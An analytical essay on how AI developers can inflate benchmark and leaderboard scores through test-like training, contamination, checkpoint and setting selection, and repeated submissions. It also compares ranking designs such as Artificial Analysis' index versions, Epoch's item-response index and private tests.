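A developer can remove every copied test question from its training data and still train for the test. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers scored documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trained a simple program to recognise the top tenth, and kept only text of that kind. The researchers state their intent, but most developers publish less about how they choose their data.

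Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first released in 2024, found a way to study such training without seeing the data. They took 56 base models and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after it, around the time when developers began to describe such practices. They fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

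where A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in its first stage of training, c is the point at which more computing starts to help, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the lead of the newer models at equal computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for the exam benchmark MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and fitted the equation again.

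| Lead in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lead disappeared because the older models caught up. To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice to copies of the older models (last two rows). This produced a lead about as large as the newer models had, and equal training then removed it.

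A further test suggests that memorised questions weren't the main cause. Newer models had no lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in their standard form, where the model doesn't see the answer options side by side. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned both into multiple-choice tests like MMLU, the newer models led by a similar margin as on MMLU. The questions were the same, so the newer models were probably better at the multiple-choice format.

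All four benchmarks counted toward the score on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, but newer models pulled ahead on only two of them. If the leaderboard weighted all four equally, the weights can't explain the difference. It could be that points were easier to gain on those two, or that training on questions and answers had become popular in general, which also makes models more useful in conversation.

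Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as misconduct. They note that the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma have said publicly that they chose their mixtures of training text partly by benchmark results. The newer models' lead still matters to a buyer who won't train the model any further, because those models, as released, did solve more arithmetic problems.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how equal training affects whole rankings. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the GSM1k work.) They trained 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings before and after. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank all models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average rose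 from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before training and 88% afterwards. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieved a similar result on two mathematics tests with a method that needs no separate training data.

Weights can change the order of a composite ranking only where its components disagree. After equal training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, so moving weight between these benchmarks would have had much less effect on which model came first. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks may therefore come from differences in how models were prepared for the tests. The evidence covers fairly small, older models and mostly multiple-choice tests. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment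 on most leading models because they can't train them freely.

### Choosing the checkpoint and the settings

A developer has to choose some checkpoint to release and some settings to test it with, so choosing the best ones is the hardest of the three methods to call improper. It can still be worth a lot. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in any one attempt. Its average over three attempts is 50%. If the developer counts a task as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, the score is

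1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Artificial Analysis uses the average of three attempts for every model in its ranking of coding agents, according to its page *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. Developers' announcements are less uniform. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) discusses a week in September when the published figures put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 in coding, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubted that order and complained that developers often say very little about the tools, prompts and number of attempts behind such scores.

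The benefit of memorising a test also depends on a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into its choice of each word. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. A developer whose model had memorised a test would therefore get its best score at a low temperature, perhaps without knowing why.

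When Artificial Analysis repeats a test, it removes the luck in the chosen checkpoint's lead, as new votes do on LM Arena. But the checkpoint may also fit these particular questions better, an advantage that remains however often the test is repeated and disappears only on new questions. The resulting drop in score looks the same as a drop caused by training on similar tasks, which is why GSM1k could not separate the two.

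### When training for a test builds a skill

Training for a test is harmless, or even useful, if the model learns something that works elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether this happens by training Olmo 3 on new versions of half of a benchmark's questions. They measured the effect on that half, the other half, and a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

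| Practised benchmark | Unpractised half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multistep reasoning about stories) | 66% to 86–88% | TrueDetective (detective puzzles): 28% to 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37% to 28–37% | ARC-Challenge (science questions): 50% to 49–51% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 46% to 54% | HumanEval (short Python programs): 55% to 67% |

The model learned something on MuSR that helped with questions it hadn't practised, but not with the detective puzzles in TrueDetective. The lack of improvement there is weaker evidence than it looks, because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on TrueDetective, and a modest improvement may not show when a model can't do a test at all. The science questions are also a poor match for logic puzzles.

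The programming result is the best evidence here that a skill can transfer. Practising one set of short programs raised the score on another set, HumanEval, by 12 points. Training on exact copies of the MBPP problems raised the score on the practised half by 17 points but left the HumanEval score slightly lower. So varied practice seems to have taught programming, while repetition mostly taught the answers. The 12-point gain is only a little over twice its standard error, though, and HumanEval is too similar to MBPP for the result to show whether a model would write better commercial software.

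The GSM1k results are also a reason not to dismiss a model just because its score is inflated. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, but it still solved more than half of the new ones, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do arithmetic even if it has seen the test.

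A developer can also answer that users care about common tasks, not transfer. If most customers want a model to fill in spreadsheets, and the benchmark consists of realistic spreadsheets, a model that has practised on thousands of them is a better product. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this objection is serious. It is much stronger for a benchmark of realistic office work than for one of logic puzzles, which few people need a model to solve.

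Each of the training runs behind the table took two to three hours on eight graphics processors, while the hypothetical developer in the theory needed a month to gain 20 points on a test. With a weight of 10%, that gain adds 2 index points. The comparison favours the method, because Olmo 3 is a small model with much room to improve, and it learned from worked solutions written by a stronger model. But reworded questions raised scores even at the rate at which near-copies occurred naturally in Olmo's training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues added reworded MuSR questions at that rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised half than copies trained without them.

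Developers can try to filter out these near-copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for instance, describes searching 1,535 training tasks for overlap with 3,251 benchmark items in both wording and meaning. Filters that compare only wording do badly. No single standard method removed more than 6.5% of the reworded equivalents that Spiesberger and colleagues had found in Olmo's data.

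### What a developer can do and a college can't

A college raises its average test score by admitting students with higher scores, which leaves fewer of them for other colleges. A developer raises its score by changing the model itself, so all developers can raise their scores at once. Competition can push every score up until the benchmark is saturated, whether or not the models have improved.

Developers can also respond to a ranking much faster than colleges can. Better teaching takes years to raise a graduation rate, but a developer can retrain a model in weeks, and a small one in hours. The developer can therefore respond to a new weight before the next revision of the index, even though Artificial Analysis revised its weights several times in 2026. Washington State worried that the formula would change during a long campaign, but that concern hardly applies to a developer.

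A developer can also find out its score in advance by running a public benchmark on every checkpoint, and drop changes that don't raise it. A college has to wait for the September list, where chance can hide the effect of a small improvement.

Colleges supply many of their own figures, and some of those figures have been false. An index operator runs the tests itself, so a developer can't report a better number except in its own advertising. But the developer can still raise the score by training the model on the test answers. If the model has memorised 200 answers, the operator will accurately count 200 correct answers. A data check like the one that exposed Columbia's inaccurate class sizes would therefore find nothing wrong.

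Most of the college formula also consists of measures, such as graduation rates, that have no test questions to learn. Entrants do take the SAT, and many practise for it, but the college doesn't train them for it and they don't see the questions beforehand.

Despite these differences, one lesson from the U.S. News rankings still holds, which is that effort goes to the points that are easiest to gain. Law schools, for example, worked harder on their LSAT medians than on their reputations, even though reputation carried more weight. In the experiments, points were also easier to gain on some AI benchmarks than on others. The same kind of practice added about 20 points on MuSR, 7 on MBPP and nothing on ZebraLogic, so with equal weights a developer that wanted a higher rank would start with MuSR. The experiments don't show that any developer has done this.

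Colleges face a limit on easy gains that AI developers don't. A law school that wants a higher median has to find real applicants with high scores and outbid its rivals for them, and it runs out of money or applicants fairly soon. A developer can keep raising its model's score on a public test until it reaches 100%. ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, but that score doesn't show how well it writes programs.

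## Private tests and changing weights: the record of design changes

A ranker can reduce such gains by withholding the questions and make them shorter-lived by replacing the test. Artificial Analysis did both in 2026.

### From 20% private to 60% in four months

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 of its index and said it had doubled private tests' share of the weight to 40%, partly to prevent gaming. It promised to raise that share again in version 5.

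| Version | Date in 2026 | Private share | Private tests and their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 16 June | about 20% | AA-Omniscience 12%, CritPt 6% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | 40% | AA-Omniscience 15%, CritPt 10%, AA-Briefcase 15% |
| 4.3 | 7 September | 45% | The same, plus AutomationBench-AA 5% |
| 5 | 27 October | 60% | The same, plus FrontierCode 15% |

(The two weights for June add up to 18%, so the 20% is rounded.) Private tests gained 42 points of weight over these months, of which 35 went to tests new to the index and 7 to private tests already in it. The index therefore became more private and added new tasks at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change affected the results.

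Artificial Analysis lists nine numbered versions of the index in 2026. Five changed the tests, and the rest changed details such as which models act as judges. U.S. News publishes one edition a year, and its 2026 edition kept the previous year's components and weights. Artificial Analysis also sees value in stability. It said in September that it had held back updates during a run of major model launches, but it then released versions 4.2 and 4.3 three days apart.

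Training for a test does less to raise a developer's index score if the test soon loses weight. GDP.pdf joined the index on 4 September with a weight of 10%, which fell to 5% after 53 days. A developer that raised its GDP.pdf score by 20 points would have gained 2 index points in September but kept only 1 in November.

General improvement holds its value better, because it also raises the score on whatever test comes next. In the example of the developer's month, training for the document test brought 1.0 index points and general improvement brought 0.8. If there is a probability q that the ranker will replace the document test before the model comes out, the expected gain from training for it is

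1.0 × (1 − q)

which is less than 0.8 as soon as q exceeds 20%.

The same pace would work badly for colleges. If U.S. News changed its weights every two months, slow work such as improving graduation rates would become the riskiest way for a college to raise its rank, while a quick change in admissions could still raise it.

### Why open-weight models fell 12 points behind

Artificial Analysis reported that in early September the best open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 44 on version 4.3, nine points behind the leaders. On 23 October the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 and took fourth place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Franzen (2026) noted in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The gap to the leader had narrowed to three points.

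Four days later version 5 replaced version 4.3, and the gap was 12 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro now scored 46, GPT-6 Astra 57 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, 58. (Moonshot had promised to release the model's parameters but hadn't yet done so. They have since appeared on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Among models that anyone could download in October, the best was 26 points behind.)

One explanation is that scores had been inflated by public question banks. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), argues that this inflation disappeared once the questions were no longer public. We can check this against the results on single tests. The last column below is the difference between the two models' scores, multiplied by the weight.

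| Test | Private | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four tests account for about 11.5 of the 12 points, so the other five add a net of about half a point. The two public tests contribute 6.9 points to the gap and the two private ones 4.7, though each pair has a combined weight of 25%. Artificial Analysis says open-weight models trail furthest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science.

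Version 5 gave 40% of its total weight to three tests that were new to the index. Two public tests together received 25%, and FrontierCode, which is private, received 15%. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, it would still have been about 9 points behind.

Open-weight models have also done well on private tests. In July, Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase with a rating of 1543, against 1574 for the leader, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At today's weight, that difference is worth 0.2 index points. On FrontierCode, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Google's closed model Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, although Gemini is 18 points ahead of DeepSeek on the overall index.

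An earlier version change allows a second comparison, with the same three models before and after. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in July, under version 4.1, Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one. Under version 4.3, with the private share more than doubled, Kimi K3 was six points behind and GPT-5.6 Sol was three behind. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, slipped almost as far as the open-weight Kimi K3. Rounding could account for a point either way, but there is no sign here of a penalty on open-weight models alone.

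Some evidence favours the gaming explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test whose hidden rules it could partly list, so familiarity may have raised that score. But Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10% in both versions, so any gain from familiarity counted equally in both and can't explain the fall.

New tests can also remove the benefit of practice, even if they are public, because developers have had no time to train for them. That explanation would fit Terminal-Bench-Science. It fits HLE-Diamond, where the gap is widest, less well because its questions come from an exam that has been public since 2025. The leading companies may even have practised more for that exam than Moonshot has.

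A cleaner test is now available. Along with version 5, Artificial Analysis published a set of AA-Omniscience questions matched in difficulty to the private ones, so models score about the same on both. If a later model does much better on the public set, the most likely reason is practice on those questions.

Test difficulty is the simplest explanation for most of the 12 points. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from all periods by a single set of tests, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". When models saturate a test, their scores bunch together, and harder tests spread them out again.

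### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a formula that shows how large this effect can be. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes it from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise around that point.

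Suppose two models have capabilities of 155 and 160, and α is 0.15. On an easy benchmark with difficulty 140, they should score 90% and 95%. On one with difficulty 157.5, they should score 41% and 59%. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 19, although neither model has changed.

Epoch AI uses the formula to build a ranking with no published weights, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It collects scores on 41 benchmarks and estimates every C, D and α at once by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as the sets of benchmarks they were tested on overlap enough to link them. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also uses it to forecast progress.

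A developer can't look up how much a point on each benchmark counts, but can work it out roughly. If two benchmarks are equally noisy, a point gained on either one moves the estimate in proportion to that benchmark's slope, α. Epoch AI puts α at 0.21 for the puzzle test ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, so a point on ARC-AGI should count about 2.6 times as much.

The number of results matters even more. If a model has n results near 50% on equally steep and equally noisy benchmarks, and its developer raises one of them by g, the estimate rises by about

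g / (n × α × 0.25)

With α at 0.15, a gain of 20 percentage points on one benchmark adds 0.13 to the estimate if the model has results on all 41 benchmarks, and 1.3 if it has only four, the minimum Epoch AI accepts. A developer that trains for one test therefore gains most when its model has few other results. Developers report some results themselves and may leave out bad ones. To limit this, Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can still optimise for certain benchmarks, and that the index will then overrate their models.

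The index favours breadth, so a highly specialised model may score low even if it is excellent in its own field. The scores also come with ranges. In data from the summer of 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, with a 90% range from 158.4 to 170.3, and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with nearly the same range. The ranges overlap so much that the order of the two models means little.

Artificial Analysis launched a similar scale, the Progress Index, with version 5 to compare models released years apart. On that scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Describing the same model as three months behind makes it sound much closer than describing it as 12 points behind.

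### Weights that fall as a test saturates

Artificial Analysis decides by hand when a benchmark has become too easy. Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia automated this decision for a ranking of models for banking work. In the scheme that Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, describes, the weight of a benchmark is

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

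Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best models of the past year. Coverage is the share of that year's models that have a score at all, and recency is higher if the newest models are among them. Each factor runs from 0 to 1. For a benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the factors multiply to a weight of 0.054. The benchmark separates the best models well, but its weight is low because few models have a score and most of those are old.

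If every leading developer trains for the same test, their scores converge and the test's weight falls towards zero, so the reward for further training disappears without anyone revising the formula. Hudson expects the scheme to reduce the weight of contaminated benchmarks too, and it should if all the leaders have memorised the test equally well. If only one has, contamination can increase the weight instead. For example, if ten models would all score 60% but one has memorised the answers and scores 95%, the standard deviation of the ten scores rises from 0 to 10.5 points, and the benchmark's weight rises with it.

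Companies can also raise a test's weight by increasing its coverage. Hudson takes the scores from public reports, many of them by developers, so a test's weight rises when companies all advertise their results on it because it makes them look good.

### Weights that readers choose

A ranker could also publish the components and let readers set the weights, since a bank might care only about long documents and a software company only about code. Letting them choose reduces the distortion that Baker measured as an angle, provided that they know what they need. Artificial Analysis offers something close to this, a tool on its website that recommends models according to the user's priorities for intelligence, speed and cost. It also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, medicine and finance, with weights based on how often each ability comes up in the field's work.

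If thousands of readers chose their own weights, a developer would in effect be ranked by the average of those weights, so the incentive would be more diffuse but would remain. Most readers may also look only at the default ranking, much like the college applicants in Luca and Smith's study.

### Giving every entrant its best weights

The "benefit of the doubt" method goes furthest in avoiding an argument about weights. Economists first used it to compare the economic performance of countries. It chooses a different set of weights for each entrant, namely the set that makes that entrant look best. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, apply it to how efficiently organisations spend money on AI. The score of entrant o is the highest value of

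w₁x₁ₒ + w₂x₂ₒ + …

where the x's are its results on the components, no weight is negative, and no entrant may score above 1 under the same weights. An entrant with a low score has no excuse, since another did better under every possible weighting.

An entrant that leads on one component can put all its weight on that component and get a perfect score, so several entrants can tie for first. Of the 39 organisations that Wong and colleagues ranked, seven had perfect scores, several of them by relying almost entirely on one of the three measures.

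Under this design, six models would tie for first place on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, because each leads at least one test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would join the tie by putting all its weight on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which would erase its 12-point gap. A developer could reach first place without a generally good model by winning whichever test was easiest, and memorising a single public benchmark would be enough. Of all these designs, this one gives developers the strongest reason to train for a test. A minimum weight for every component would weaken that reason, but the ranker would then have to justify the minimum.

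### How repeated use wears out a private test

A private test can lose its value even if nobody sees the questions. Each published score reveals a little about the hidden items, and a developer that submits many models can keep whatever happened to work on those items.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how large a hidden test must be to withstand this. In their model, a benchmark has d criteria, such as nine separate tests, and n hidden questions for each. In each of k rounds, a developer submits a model and a user asks for a ranking under some set of weights. Both may base their choices on all the earlier answers. The evaluator replies with an estimate of the best score so far under those weights. The test is reliable if all k replies are probably close to what the models would score on unlimited fresh questions.

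The number of questions needed in the worst case is

n ∝ log k, if d is fixed

n ∝ √k, if d is at least C × log k

where C is a constant. The difference is large. When the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, log k doubles but √k becomes ten times as large.

With one fixed set of weights, the leaderboard's reply changes only when a model beats the record, so most submissions reveal nothing. With many sets, a model can be the best under one of them without being the best overall. Allouah and Duchi give an example with three models and two criteria. The models' error rates are (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). Under equal weights, the second model beats the first, with an average error of 0.4 against 0.5. If only the second criterion counts, the third model wins with 0.1. Each model is a new best under some set of weights, so each reveals something about the hidden questions.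 The number of models that can set new bests in this way grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

Allouah and Duchi also tested their attack on real data from four collections of language-model benchmarks. Their entries were "routers", simple programs that send each question to one of two existing models, initially at random. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker used the feedback on each router to combine them by majority vote. In one version of the attack, the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it revealed a router's score on each task if no earlier entry had done at least as well on every task.

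In 95% of trials, averaged over the four collections, the final router built with the richer feedback ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. With the overall score alone, this happened in 49% of trials. On HELM Lite, one of the four collections, it happened in 99% of trials with the richer feedback and under 1% with the overall score alone.

Nobody could enter 32,768 models in the Artificial Analysis index, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their bound describes a worst case and includes an unknown constant. Still, the index publishes a separate score for each of its nine tests. It covered 709 models in October, and the natural logarithm of 709 is about 6.6, so nine criteria are not obviously few by comparison. Some of the private tests are also small. The physics test, for example, has 40 questions.

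Readers can apply their own weights only if the ranker publishes the component scores, but developers can use those scores as feedback to fit their models to the test, which makes it less reliable over time. Replacing the questions, as Artificial Analysis often does, means that this feedback has to build up again from zero.

Artificial Analysis usually tests a closed model through an online service that the developer runs, so even private questions, though not their answers, pass through the developer's computers. There is no evidence that any developer has kept the questions for training, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if one had.

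### What secrecy and revision cost

OpenAI's engineers could find flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the questions and the tests. Outsiders can't do this for a private benchmark, and private benchmarks have errors too. Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous and mistaken questions in AA-Omniscience for version 5. Within weeks, it also regraded every model on the physics test after the test's creators improved the marking. It publishes samples of some private tests, which let readers judge the style of the questions but not whether a particular answer key is right.

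Readers therefore have to trust whoever holds the questions, and some of the holders do business in the same market. Cognition, for example, sells AI coding tools and owns FrontierCode, and nobody outside Cognition and its partners can repeat the marking. A public method is easier to check. Epoch AI discloses that it did the research behind its index with Google DeepMind, which also paid for the research and whose parent company's models the index ranks. But Epoch AI publishes its formula and much of its data, so a critic who suspects favouritism can repeat the calculation.

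Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June and the same model scored 50 in September because the tests had changed. Until November 2026, the website Globaia used the index for a chart of the AI race since 2023. It then switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index because, it explains, version 5 had rescored only the newest models. Epoch AI's scores also change, usually by a few points, whenever it adds data and refits the formula.

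Fast revision also makes it harder to find out whether weights influence developers. U.S. News kept the old law school formula long enough for researchers to compare how schools behaved under it and under the new one. The weights that Artificial Analysis set in September lasted less than eight weeks, which was too short for a developer to train a large model in response.
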